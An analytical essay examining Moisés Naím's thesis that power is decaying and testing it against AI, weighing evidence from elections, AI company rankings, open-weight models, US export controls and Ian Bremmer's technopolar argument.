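# Moisés Naím on whether artificial intelligence concentrates or disperses power

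## What is Moisés Naím's theory of power?

Moisés Naím is a Venezuelan writer on international politics, a former trade minister of Venezuela and a former editor of the magazine *Foreign Policy*. In *The End of Power* (2013), he argued that power is decaying, meaning that it has become easier to get, harder to use and easier to lose. *The Revenge of Power* (2022) is about the autocrats who fight that decay. Artificial intelligence seems to pose a serious challenge to these ideas, because a few companies and states hold the most capable systems. How serious the challenge is depends on what Naím means by power and decay, which is narrower than the books' titles suggest.

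Naím's theory grew out of his disappointment as a minister in Venezuela. In February 1989 he had just joined a government that had won election by a large margin when riots broke out in Caracas over its plans to cut subsidies and raise fuel prices. Naím (2015) recalls in *Het einde van macht*, the Dutch edition of the first book, that he had very little ability to deploy money or mobilise people, even though his big economic portfolio gave him enormous power on paper. He put this down to Venezuela's weak institutions. Then he went to work for the World Bank and met the same feeling of impotence among heads of state and ministers elsewhere, as he told an interviewer in *Lessons for Those in Power* (Naím, 2013).

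### Power and the barriers around it

In that interview Naím defines power as the ability "to make others do or stop doing something, now, or in the future". The definition in the book is equivalent, and it is close to the one the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in 1957, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Power in this sense exists only between parties. An army, a treasury or a market share is a resource, and the same resource may influence one opponent but not another.

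People who have power tend to keep it because barriers shield them from rivals. Naím takes the idea from economics, where a barrier to entry is whatever keeps new firms out of a market, and extends it to every field. Barriers to power can include election laws, the weapons of the army and police, capital, exclusive access to a resource, advertising budgets, technology, a seductive brand or the moral authority of a religious leader. Naím argues that these barriers weakened fast in the three decades before the book. He groups the causes into three "revolutions", which he calls More, Mobility and Mentality.

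More is the growth in the number of almost everything: people, countries, parties, companies, weapons, students. In *The End of Power*, a book extract in the magazine *Reason*, Naím (2013) cites an estimate that the global middle class doubled from about one billion people in 1980 to two billion in 2012. Larger numbers alone make people harder to control, but Naím gives at least as much weight to changes in their lives. People live longer, more of them can read, and fewer spend the day looking for food, so they have time and money for other things, including opposition. Barriers built to hold back a small, poor population fail when people are so numerous and better off.

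Mobility, by contrast, lets people go around a barrier that may still be standing. "Power needs a captive audience," Naím writes. Voters, workers, customers or believers with nowhere else to go must accept the terms on offer. Those terms lose their force when people can leave, or when money and ideas can reach them from outside. The number of migrants worldwide rose by 37 percent in two decades, to 214 million, and some of them also come back. AnnaLee Saxenian of the University of California, Berkeley, found that Taiwanese, Indian, Israeli and Chinese immigrants who had worked in Silicon Valley later invested in or founded companies in their home countries, where their habits clashed with older, more monopolistic ways of doing business.

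Mentality follows from the other two, because people who know that others live better, and who have alternatives, stop deferring to authority. Part of Naím's evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has tracked attitudes in more than 80 countries since 1990 and whose researchers report growing support for individual autonomy and less tolerance of authoritarian rule. He also offers an anecdote from India, where divorce was once thought shameful and there is now a lively trade in matrimonial advertisements for divorced people in their eighties. The barrier that protected those in power was the belief that the priest, the party or the elders deserved obedience, and it weakens as people stop believing it.

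Naím uses the term "micropowers" for the actors who benefit, such as insurgents, fringe parties, start-ups, hackers and small evangelical churches. They lack the size that was once needed to compete, and they mostly obstruct their large rivals rather than replace them. In *Book Traces History and Decline of Political Power*, a 2013 PBS NewsHour television interview, Naím said that the Taliban were not winning against the Western coalition in Afghanistan but were denying it victory. When enough actors can do this, the result is what the political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls a vetocracy, a system in which many actors can block a decision and none can carry one through. Naím welcomes the trouble this makes for dictators and monopolists, but he worries about its effect on elected governments that have to agree on a budget or cut carbon emissions.

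Naím says that neither the internet nor information technology in general causes the decay of power, because they are tools that need users who already have aims and motives. Millions of Egyptians joined the demonstrations that led to the fall of Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but the Facebook page said to have stirred them up never had more than 350,000 members. More than three-quarters of the people who clicked on Twitter links about the uprisings in Egypt and Libya lived outside the Arab world. Naím gives more weight to a generation of healthy, educated young people without jobs. He adds that rulers can use these technologies too, as Iran's did to identify and arrest members of the opposition Green Movement. Naím was not writing about AI, but his theory implies that a new technology can concentrate or disperse power, depending on which barriers it lowers or raises, and for whom.

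### The numbers behind the claim

Naím knew his thesis went against common opinion and collected figures from many fields to support it. His opening example is chess, where software and online play helped far more people reach the top. There were 88 grandmasters in 1972 and about 1,200 when he wrote. A reviewer for E-IR, an international relations website, found the argument sensible for chess but less so for other things.

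The business figures are more direct evidence for the theory because they measure how long a lead lasts. Naím (2013), in *Corporate Power Is Decaying. Get Used to It*, cites the economists Diego Comin and Thomas Philippon, who found that in 1980 an American company in the top fifth of its industry had a 10 percent risk of dropping out of that tier within five years. Two decades later the risk was 25 percent. Chief executives' jobs also became less secure. The head of a Fortune 500 company in 1992 had a 36 percent chance of keeping the job for another five years, compared with 25 percent in 1998. But both sets of figures are American and end around 2000, before most of today's big technology companies grew large.

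In his book, Naím reports that the militarily weaker side achieved its strategic aims in 12 percent of the lopsided wars that broke out between 1800 and 1849, and in 55 percent of those that broke out between 1950 and 1998. He credits a Harvard study, and his description fits *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001), an article written at Harvard's Kennedy School. *How the Weak Win Wars* includes a war only if the stronger side had at least five times the power of the weaker. It measures power as population multiplied by armed forces, and halves the stronger side's total because great powers have commitments elsewhere.

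The figures are fairly accurate but need a correction. Arreguin-Toft's later book of the same name, *How the Weak Win Wars*, puts the weaker side's share of victories at 11.8 percent for the first period (four wars out of 34) and 51.2 percent for 1950 to 1999 (22 out of 43). The weaker side therefore won about half the wars in the later period, and coding a few of them differently would change the result. The timing fits Naím's argument less well. The share had already reached 20.5 percent in the second half of the nineteenth century and 34.9 percent in the first half of the twentieth, so more than half of the rise came before 1950, well before the three decades in which he says the barriers gave way.

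Naím's explanation also differs from the source's. Arreguín-Toft argues that strong states lose when they choose the wrong strategy to counter their opponent's, and that this interaction matters more than each side's initial power. In *Obstacles to enduring peace in asymmetric conflicts*, Arreguín-Toft (2007) adds that the understanding of what counts as victory may have changed. The war data support the claim that size gives less of an advantage than it did, but only weakly support the three revolutions as the reason.

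### Concentration, dispersal and decay

None of these figures shows how many actors hold power, which is the point readers of Naím most easily misunderstand. Power is concentrated when a few actors hold a large share of it in some field. It disperses when it spreads over more actors than before. It decays when those who hold it, however few, can do less with it and lose it sooner.

Suppose three firms sell 90% of a product, and twenty years later three firms still do. At the start, the leading firm could expect to stay ahead for a decade and to raise prices without losing many customers. By the end, a lead lasts eighteen months and customers leave at the first price increase. Each firm's power has decayed, even though the market is just as concentrated and power has not dispersed.

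Naím distinguishes the decay of power, which makes it harder to use and keep, from its shift or dispersal to new players, which he considers only part of the change. His example in the business article is the brewer AB InBev, which sold almost one in five of the world's beers. He thought its Brazilian owners were no less vulnerable than the people they had replaced. Fortune (2015) quotes him as saying that he "would never argue" that important concentrations of power had gone, only that the people in control of them could do less. When the PBS interviewer asked whether power had become harder to keep and use or had spread to more people, he said both. He therefore expects decay and dispersal to occur together, but his claim that power is decaying does not depend on its being dispersed.

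A list of giant companies or entrenched presidents therefore doesn't refute the theory. This defence has a drawback, because "decay" covers several things that don't always happen together. Naím told Fortune's audience in 2015 that Vladimir Putin had less power than five years earlier, because of the economic turmoil that sanctions had caused. That may be true of what Putin could do, but sanctions are little evidence of whether he was any easier to remove, and a ruler may well respond to pressure from abroad by tightening his hold at home. China fits the theory less well. In 2013 Naím thought it almost unimaginable that a Chinese president could launch changes as sweeping as the reforms of the 1990s. In a later column for *El País*, he recalled that people had believed ten years before that a committee, and no longer one man, led China.

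### The revenge of power

*The Revenge of Power* tries to address such cases. In the introduction, which Macmillan has published online, Naím restates the first book's thesis and then says that a backlash was inevitable. He argues that what he calls centrifugal forces, which scatter and weaken power, provoked centripetal forces, which concentrate it again. Leaders who want unlimited power, for life if possible, saw that the old kind of power was failing and developed new ways to win and keep it. His examples span the political spectrum and include Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Viktor Orbán in Hungary, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey, Narendra Modi in India, Nayib Bukele in El Salvador and Donald Trump. He says such leaders have learned to exploit trends that include migration, middle-class insecurity, social media and artificial intelligence, which he mentions in passing.

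Their methods are the three Ps: populism, polarization and post-truth. Populism sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and casts the leader as the people's saviour. Polarization turns political opponents into enemies, so that supporters will forgive their own side almost anything. Post-truth goes beyond ordinary lying, to the point where citizens no longer expect to agree on what is true. In *La revancha de los poderosos*, the Spanish edition, Naím (2022) opens the part on the three Ps with the worldwide attack on checks and balances, which are the courts, legislatures and other bodies that limit a government. Leaders use the three Ps to win support, then use that support to weaken those limits slowly, while keeping up the appearance of democracy. Naím has described this in a column as a slow-motion coup d'état by leaders who dismantle what they pretend to protect.

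Naím presents the second book as a sequel to the first, and the mechanism it describes does continue the first book's argument. In the 2013 extract, he had already conceded that the big players were fighting back and in many cases still prevailing. The last chapter of the first book also had a section on making life harder for the "terrible simplifiers", who look a good deal like the populists of the second. JMK (2020), reviewing the first book in *Moisés Naím* before the second appeared, wrote that the rise of elected strongmen made Naím's pages on the spread of democracy look dated, but that a president who exerts power by wrecking the institutions of his own state might also support the thesis.

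Naím's second book revises the forecast of his first. In 2013 he pointed to the fall in the number of countries under autocrats, from 89 in 1977 to 22 in 2011, as a sign of where things were heading. By 2022 he was calling the outcome of the struggle "far from predetermined" and asking why power concentrates in some places while it fragments in others. This view is more believable but harder to test. A theory in which one force disperses power and another concentrates it can fit almost any result unless it specifies when each will win, and Naím raises that question in the second book's introduction without settling it.

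### The elections of 2024

Naím's best recent evidence that power is decaying comes from elections. In a December 2024 column, which Primicias (2024) reprinted from *El País*, he wrote that 2024 was the first year in which the governing party lost vote share in every election held in the developed world. He blamed "antipolitics", a contempt for the political system itself, and drew on the analyst Martin Gurri, who had warned in 2014 that the internet would destabilise Western democracies by giving discontented people a voice. This explanation gives the internet a larger role than Naím gave it in 2013.

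The claim comes from an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, using ParlGov, a research database of elections and governments. According to the original wording, quoted in Inside Story, incumbents lost ground in all ten of the major countries that ParlGov tracks and that voted in 2024, for the first time in almost 120 years of records. *What the 'Year of Democracy' Taught Us* (Goddard 2024) reports that the newspaper's count had risen to 12 out of 12 "developed western countries" by the end of December. The record holds for a mainly European group, so Naím's "every" overstates it. In Taiwan, a rich democracy outside that group, the ruling party lost 17.1 points in the presidential vote but gained 2.2 in the legislative vote. Mexico, a poorer democracy, elected the governing party's chosen successor as president. A wider count by the polling site 538, which VOA reported,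 found that incumbents lost seats or vote share in more than 80 percent of democracies. In *The Atlantic* the following year, Naím used the safer phrase "virtually everywhere".

Losing votes also doesn't always mean losing office. Modi stayed on with the help of coalition partners, though many other incumbents fell. In *Since the pandemic, incumbents have been ousted in 40 of 54 elections*, a count limited to Western democracies, Rising, Lawless and Riccardi (2024) offer a different diagnosis in their headline, "a kind of electoral long COVID". Pew Research Center likewise found economic trouble to be the consistent theme of the year. On that reading, voters were punishing whoever was in charge when prices rose, and power itself need not have changed. Naím concedes that it is hard to say whether the three Ps caused the revolt against incumbents or resulted from it. Governing parties should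 recover as the pandemic's economic effects wear off if the pandemic was to blame, but keep losing even in good years if power is decaying.

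## Does Naím think AI concentrates power or disperses it?

Naím thinks AI both concentrates and disperses power. He said so at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in May 2022, when Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded GZERO Media, asked him whether AI necessarily centralises power. In his later column and interviews on AI, he mostly discusses its general benefits and dangers and doesn't say which effect will be stronger. His 2026 remarks about power in general allow a fuller answer, but the parts of that answer about AI are this report's reconstruction.

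### The exchange at Davos

GZERO Media's *Next steps for a world at a make-or-break moment* (2022) lists Naím among Bremmer's guests at that year's Davos meeting, scheduled for 22 to 26 May (World Economic Forum, 2022). ChatGPT was released six months later. The transcript in GZERO Media's *Latin America Faces Perfect Storm for Nasty Politics* begins with the power of Davos. Naím said that Davos was not where leaders make decisions, and that whatever power it had came from clear ideas. That year he found mainly confusion, which he said "erodes power".

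Bremmer then asked where power would lie in five years. Naím replied that it would "continue to be concentrated in algorithms and leaders and their followers". He said nobody knew which sectors or regions would anchor it. He expected that AI would affect power, as would new kinds of leaders and followers who make new demands of them.

The forecast's five years end in May 2027, but it is too vague to judge as right or wrong. Leaders and followers matter in every political system, so the algorithms are the only distinctive part, and Naím did not say whose algorithms he meant. An algorithm that ranks the news or approves loans gives whoever runs it influence over people. The forecast would fit a world where one company runs most of these algorithms or one where thousands of organisations each run their own.

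GZERO Media made Naím's claim sound bolder than it was. It wrote in the summary above the transcript that the locus of power would shift "from geography to artificial intelligence". Naím had said that power would *continue* to be concentrated in algorithms, so he wasn't describing a shift. He had also said that he didn't know power's geographical anchors, not that geography would stop mattering.

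Bremmer then asked whether the development of AI was necessarily a centralising force. "It's both," Naím said, because "all technologies are double-edged swords", very good for some things and very bad for others. That reason doesn't quite fit the question, which was about concentration, not benefit and harm. For example, a health ministry could use one central system to catch cancers early, and a thousand unconnected gangs could use cheap software to rob pensioners. "Both" most naturally means that AI will centralise power in some places and disperse it in others, but Naím gave no example of either.

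### What he has said since

A year later, Naím gave his longest treatment of AI in *This time it's different*, a column for *El País*. He starts out sceptical of claims that an invention will change everything, then argues that AI is one of the rare exceptions. He says it will affect rich and poor, democrats and autocrats. In *Democracy Dialogues*, a conversation at the Americas Society/Council of the Americas, he called it "a humanity story". In the column, he shows the speed of the change by citing a report by the bank UBS, which found that ChatGPT passed 100 million active users two months after its launch, compared with nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram.

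Naím credits AI with helping to fight climate change and diagnose serious illness. But he expects dictators, terrorists, scammers and criminals to exploit it very soon, and he describes software that can learn a person's voice and hold a conversation in it without the listener realising. He doubts that anyone can prevent this, arguing that efforts to contain new technologies don't work and citing the continued spread of nuclear weapons. A group of experts had just called for a moratorium on AI research, which he took as a sign that even they thought society was not ready. He concludes that the only option is to adapt as quickly as possible.

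Naím doesn't discuss who controls AI in this argument. He mentions OpenAI only as the maker of ChatGPT, and the businesspeople he cites are worried about AI. Tom Siebel, the head of an AI company, calls the risks "terrifying", and Elon Musk warns of the destruction of civilisation. Naím says nothing about what it costs to train a leading model or how few companies can afford to. If anything, the column leans towards dispersal, since his main fear is that too many people will have a dangerous tool. But his list of likely abusers includes both dictators, who already command a state, and scammers who may own little more than a laptop, and AI could strengthen both groups.

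The nuclear comparison also weakens his argument. Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1945. Attempts to stop their spread failed, but some eighty years later only nine governments have nuclear weapons. If AI spread the same way, it would stay highly concentrated. AI may well spread faster, because people can copy software but not enriched uranium. In that case, the history of nuclear weapons is a poor guide to AI.

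Naím sounded less resigned in a 2024 interview with the Spanish news agency EFE about an anthology of his columns. He said he was enthusiastic about what AI could do in health and education, but afraid because people were already using it to spread confusion and propaganda. He called some kind of state regulation indispensable, even if innovation moves too fast for governments to keep up.

This is hard to reconcile with the column unless he wants rules on how people use AI rather than on who may have it. He didn't specify, but the details matter because, in his own theory, rules are among the barriers that protect the powerful from rivals. Requiring an expensive licence for every model would shut out small competitors and help the largest companies, while forcing those companies to share their technology would do the opposite. We therefore can't infer from Naím's support for regulation whether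 he would rather see AI in few hands or many.

In the same interview, Naím said that Bolivia, Chile and Argentina together produce more lithium than anyone else, and that Latin America could be to this century what Saudi Arabia was to the last. He connected lithium with AI again that July, when Toro Nader (2024) interviewed him for the Spanish magazine *Ethic*, though he added that the region has terrible governments. This is about as close as he comes to naming countries outside the great powers that could gain influence through AI. But lithium goes mostly into batteries, and it gives a country much less leverage over AI than advanced chips would. When Toro Nader asked which neglected development might mark the coming years, Naím named negotiations between China and the United States, and AI, which he called incredibly important and little understood.

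*Democracy does not disappear overnight; it is first hollowed out from within* (Blázquez, 2026), another *Ethic* interview, raised the question of power more directly in May 2026. Blázquez described a technological revolution "that is concentrating wealth and power" and asked where AI's disruption was leading. "No one truly knows," Naím answered, in the English translation. He called the technology both a triumph and a threat, and noted that even some leading figures in the industry admit they are not fully prepared to manage its consequences. He said AI amplifies human capabilities and that the great question is whether it will amplify irresponsibility too. He neither accepted nor disputed the interviewer's premise that AI concentrates power, so it should not be quoted as his view.

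His answer suggests one way that AI could contribute to the decay of power, though he has not drawn the connection himself. He had said at Davos that confusion erodes power. If the people who build AI cannot foresee what it will do, they may find their own power hard to use. The effect could easily be small, since a company can profit for years from a product whose consequences it doesn't understand.

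### Large, but easy to lose?

Earlier in the interview with Blázquez, Naím was asked about geopolitics and said that current events confirm the thesis of *The End of Power*, but that "vast concentrations of power" still exist. He listed the United States, China, Russia, the major technology companies and the large financial conglomerates. He said that even they find today's world increasingly difficult to govern, and that the superpowers are "no longer omnipotent".

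He has defended the thesis in similar terms before. In April 2022, a month before Davos, he gave a talk to SMA, a US Department of Defense research programme. According to SMA's summary (2022), he said that political power had decayed over the previous ten years and also described a worldwide shift towards autocracy.

AI does not come up in his 2026 answer about concentration. Applied to AI, the argument would run like this:

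1. Power is decaying. (Naím)
2. A few states and companies nevertheless hold enormous power. (Naím)
3. Even they find the world harder to govern than before. (Naím)
4. The leaders in AI are among these states and companies. (Partly Naím, who names the United States, China and the technology giants, but not on account of AI)
5. AI will not protect its leaders from the decay that affects everyone else. (Reconstruction)
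6. A few actors can therefore dominate AI while power continues to decay. (Reconstruction)

This is consistent, because power can be large and short-lived at once. A company might have a model so good that governments accept its terms and customers pay whatever it charges, then lose most of them the following spring when a rival releases a better one. Until then, the company would have great power by Naím's definition, because it could make many people do things they would rather not do. Its market share on any given day would be a very poor predictor of how long that power could last.

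But Naím's claims about the giants do not fully support the conclusion. Their struggle to govern the world shows limits on how well they can use power, but leaves open how soon they will lose it. Governing the world is also a strange test for a company, since a firm that cannot end a war or calm a parliament may still be able to raise its prices and fend off competitors. Even for superpowers, being "no longer omnipotent" is weak evidence of decline, given that the United States lost the Vietnam War at a time when few doubted its strength.

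The argument depends most on the claim that AI will not protect its leaders, and Naím has not made a case for it. The claim is wrong if AI lets those leaders keep their lead. The company with the best model could use it to build the next one before its rivals can, or customers could lose the ability to leave. The Fundación Pablo Iglesias (2026), a foundation linked to Spain's Socialist party, warns of the second possibility in a report on AI policy. It argues that a small group of mostly American corporations now controls the chips, cloud services, data, models and distribution channels, and that whoever controls these controls a growing share of the economy, security and the production of knowledge. It says Europe risks structural dependence as well as falling behind. Naím wrote in 2013 that power needs a captive audience, and Europeans would be one if they had no other supplier.

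AI might also reduce how much the powerful need other people. The three revolutions weaken those in charge because workers, voters and soldiers can make demands, leave or stop deferring. A company or ministry that hands their work to AI has fewer people to keep happy. People could then be as numerous, mobile and disrespectful as Naím describes and still have less influence over those above them. He has not addressed this possibility in his published remarks on AI. If it happened, it would weaken his theory more than any count of the companies leading the field.

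*The Revenge of Power* gives another reason to doubt that the giants will accept their limits. In the introduction, which the Spanish bookseller Marcial Pons reproduces, Naím writes that dependent and limited power does not satisfy aspiring autocrats. Where they break free of those limits, power is no longer hard for them to use. Gisela Kozak Rovero drew that conclusion in a review for *Letras Libres*, excerpted on Naím's website under *Otros Medios*. She reads the book as showing that autocrats have put an end to the end of power. Four years later, Naím said that events confirm the original thesis, which is compatible with this reading only if he thinks the autocrats' gains are partial or won't last.

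### Does it matter who is on top?

Critics on the left doubt that the fall of particular leaders tells us much about power. *An End of Power?*, an essay on the progressive American news site Truthout, accuses Naím of claiming that power no longer exists. He has never claimed that, and his list of vast concentrations of power in 2026 contradicts it. The essay makes a better point when it argues that he is describing power shifting and becoming less firmly tied to its old holders. Heads of companies and international institutions feel less secure than they did, it says, but the economic processes they used to manage still rule everyone else, "in a less orderly fashion".

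The main example is Greece in 2015. Voters had elected Syriza, until recently a tiny party, on a promise to reject the country's loans as illegitimate. The European Central Bank insisted that Greece not default. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, threatened to cut off Greece's capital and demanded lower pensions, higher taxes and sales of public assets. Truthout takes this as proof that Greek voters had very little power over their future. Syriza's experience fits Naím's view fairly well, since the party won office easily and then could do little with it, but the creditors are a poor fit because they got most of what they wanted.

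The essay does not discuss AI, but its objection applies to it. If the lead in AI passes from one company to another every few months, each company's power is brief, as Naím would expect. But a translator who has lost her work to AI is no better off, and neither is a government that has to rent its computing from whichever company is ahead. Naím's definition makes this hard to see, because he treats power as something one party exercises over another, and a market that leaves people without choices isn't a party. The leading company can use his theory to judge how safe its position is, but the theory is much less useful to the people who depend on whichever company leads.

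In *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles*, the Spanish philosopher Diéguez (2026) makes a related complaint about AI itself. Diéguez argues that the real danger is the elite that controls the technology, and that its members stir up fear of an apocalypse so that governments will leave them free to act, not because they want regulation. Diéguez would presumably be suspicious of the warnings from Siebel and Musk that Naím passed on in 2023. This complaint is also easier to check than Truthout's, because the members of an elite can be identified and followed over time. If the same investors and executives stay in charge while companies rise and fall, power has decayed for the companies but not for the people who own and run them.

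## Can power be decaying when a few technology companies lead in AI?

Naím has long acknowledged that technology companies are powerful. In an interview republished by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the think tank where he works, he named Google's chief executive, the Pentagon and the president of China as "very powerful even today".

The Spanish edition of Naím's second book has a 24-page chapter on corporate power, with a title that translates as "Corporate power: permanent or ephemeral?" In 2013 he had written flatly that corporate power was decaying, so the question mark suggests some doubt, unless it is rhetorical. In *Moisés Naím on the New Dynamics of Political Power* (2022), a Democracy Paradox podcast interview about the book, he described social media as a weapon against democracy and said that millions of individuals now took part in propaganda that governments used to run alone.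 His comments covered what the networks do for politicians, but not how much power their owners have.

Naím comes closer to discussing the owners in *How our language got disrupted*, a 2023 column on business jargon. He objects that companies such as Facebook and YouTube are called "platforms", which hides that they are for-profit corporations. He blames our "allergic reaction to authority and hierarchy" for our habit of using euphemisms for power relations. That remark is awkward for his theory, which counts the loss of deference among the forces that weaken people in charge. In the column, people in charge cope with that loss by changing their vocabulary. An executive called "Chief Evangelist" can still lay off employees called "the team".

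Naím's index of his columns from about 2023 to 2025 lists none on Elon Musk or the other technology executives close to President Trump, so how his three claims apply to AI companies has to be inferred.

### The three claims applied to AI companies

OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and both now compete with Google to build the best model in the world. Naím wrote in 2013 that power was shifting "from corporate leviathans to nimble start-ups", and these two companies appear to be excellent examples. Google could not keep them out, even though it had the money, the data and many of the best researchers.

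But the start-ups grew with money from the largest technology companies. Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested billions in Anthropic. Bremmer says in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025) that only a few companies have the data, computing power and talent that advanced AI requires. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 percent of the world market for cloud computing, or computing power rented over the internet, according to *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a scholarly forum on technology billionaires by Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025). The legal scholar Tim Wu argues in *The Age of Extraction*, which the Washington Monthly reviewed, that Google and Amazon use their position as essential infrastructure to charge smaller businesses more and more. An AI start-up with a good model is still one of those businesses if it rents its computing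 power from them.

*Power Failure?*, a review of Naím's first book in the *Journal of Democracy*, sums up the book's basic idea as the declining importance of size. In AI, however, the size of the computing budget matters a great deal. New companies still enter the field. Musk's xAI and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all date from 2023, but each had a rich sponsor: Musk himself, a hedge fund and the technology group Alibaba, respectively. Gaining power in AI has turned out to require a lot of capital but little experience.

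The US government's restrictions on leading AI companies in 2026 illustrate the claim that power is harder to use. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a licensing system in practice.

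Anthropic therefore could not sell two of the world's most capable products for nearly three weeks. This fits Naím's wording better than his explanation, which relies on customers who leave, followers who stop deferring and small actors who get in the way. Here the US government, one of the largest actors in the world, stopped a much smaller one. The Commerce Department did this quite easily, using powers it already had and without a vote in Congress. The government gained the power that Anthropic lost, so power shifted more than it decayed.

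Prices are better evidence for Naím's view. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that it did about as well at coding as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for about half the cost per task. A company can't charge whatever it likes when its customers have an alternative like that.

Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of AI models, which combines its tests, also seems to support the claim that power is easier to lose. Google took first place on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon, a model then open only to selected users, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Three weeks later, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis placed Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's lead had lasted less than a month, but the same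 three companies still held the top places.

Changes of this kind can happen without any decay of power. Suppose three companies each release a model every three months, a month apart, and each new model is slightly better than the best one before it. First place then changes hands every month, but no fourth company gets near the top, and a customer who dislikes the terms of all three has no alternative. Suppose instead that one company stays first for ten years while newcomers take half its customers. The ranking never changes, but the barriers around the leader have weakened. The arrival of new rivals is therefore much stronger evidence of decay than a change of order among old ones.

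Naím's evidence follows this logic. Comin and Philippon, the economists he cites, counted companies that dropped out of the top fifth of their industry, so they would not have counted a swap between first and third place. In the same article, Naím warns against "elevator thinking", the obsession with who is going up and who is coming down. He feared that rankings would distract people from the weakness of all the competitors, but in AI they could just as easily obscure how strong the leading companies are as a group.

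One danger is that a leading AI company will use its best model to build the next one and gain a permanent lead. If that were happening, first place should have stopped changing hands, but as of November 2026 it had not.

### How much difference do open-weight models make?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter more to Naím's argument than the order of the top three. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

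In Naím's terms this is Mobility. If a company raises its prices or changes its rules, a customer can move to a model about as good as the company's own was in the autumn. A leading AI company can therefore charge for being three months ahead, but it will struggle to charge for older capabilities. Nobody can take back a copy of such a model once it is on the customer's computers, so the Commerce Department's order would not have affected a business that relied on one in June 2026.

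A three-month gap matters little for many uses, such as summarizing contracts at a law firm. It matters more when two sides are fighting, because a bank that defends itself with last spring's model may face an attacker with this autumn's. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Large models also need a lot of computing power to run, which most users would rent from the same few cloud companies. And the supply of open models depends on firms such as Moonshot and Amazon continuing to give them away.

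### Companies that act like states

Bremmer disagrees with Naím about how freely the largest companies can act. His "technopolar" argument is that a handful of them have taken so much control over societies, economies and national security that they behave as sovereigns and compete with states. As evidence, he cites the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Congress and the courts could not respond, but Facebook and Twitter quickly removed President Trump from their platforms, payment companies cut him off, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used.

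A few executives silenced a sitting president within days, which contradicts the claim that power is harder to use but is consistent with the claim that it is easy to lose. Twitter let Trump back in 2022 and Facebook in 2023. In January 2025, technology leaders sat in front of his cabinet at his second inauguration. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller (2025) took this as a sign of their new visibility, which he thinks could make them more vulnerable politically.

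Bremmer's example from the war in Ukraine is harder for Naím to answer. In 2022, Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online through its Starlink satellites. Bremmer (2025) recounts in *The Technopolar Paradox* that, months later, Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone strike, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. In the forum by Atal and colleagues, Alina Utrata writes that Musk disabled access to thwart a planned counteroffensive, which is a more aggressive act and may be a separate episode. Erin Lockwood quotes a Pentagon official who complained that there was no contract to hold Musk to. Naím's three revolutions give no reason to expect that a private citizen could overrule two governments during a war.

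Legal tools seem to explain the difference between Musk in 2022 and Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon had none that it thought would work, while the Commerce Department had export controls. Bremmer wrote in 2025 that no government could move fast enough to rein in the AI companies. The events of June 2026 count against that claim, at least for the American government and American companies.

By then Bremmer had changed his main argument and saw companies and states as merging more than competing. New technologies need state support to grow, so technology leaders who once wanted to escape the state now try to capture it. Musk, for example, spent nearly $300 million helping Trump return to office. In China the party controls the companies. Bremmer thinks the American and Chinese systems are converging on centralised, unaccountable power.

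Much of this evidence measures concentration, which Naím accepts, and the merger of company and state power resembles the backlash he describes in *The Revenge of Power*. The merger contradicts him where the combined power is easier to use than the company's or the state's was alone. Lockwood's examples involve Starlink, which Cameroon, Namibia and South Africa restricted in 2024. In 2025, while Musk was running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was cutting foreign aid, the US ambassador pressed the Gambia to license Starlink under the threat of such cuts. Lesotho promised a licence in exchange for goodwill. These are different countries, so the comparison is only suggestive, but small states seem to have found it easier to refuse a company alone than one backed by the US government.

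Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, also writing in the forum, think the state is the more powerful partner. They point to Apple, which tried to stay neutral between the United States and China and moved some production to India and Vietnam, but was reprimanded by the Trump administration for not moving production to America. If they are right, technology companies do find their power harder to use, but mainly because of Washington rather than micropowers.

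Bremmer also argues, in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, a column that the Nepali news site Khabarhub republished in August 2025, that the internet first spread power and then centralised it among those who controlled the most data. He expects closed AI models to centralise power further unless open-source models prevail, and he mentions engineers and activists in Taiwan who are building an open-source model on DeepSeek.

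Under Naím's theory, customers can escape a closed model once an open one is good enough to switch to, even if it isn't the best. Bremmer's more serious challenge is his prediction that models will know people better than people know themselves and will "program" them. Naím's argument about all three revolutions depends on people's demands being their own. If a company could shape those demands, its customers would be captive even with a dozen rivals to choose from. But Bremmer gives no evidence of how strongly AI models sway their users.

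### Founders and their companies

Naím relied on figures showing that chief executives lose their jobs sooner than they used to. Maha Rafi Atal's introduction to the forum explains why this may not apply to technology founders. Many of their companies have two classes of shares, which keep control with the founder even after outsiders own most of the company. Outside shareholders in Meta cannot remove Mark Zuckerberg, who has run it since 2004. His hold on the company contradicts the claim that power is easier to lose, and would do so even if Meta's products lost ground every year.

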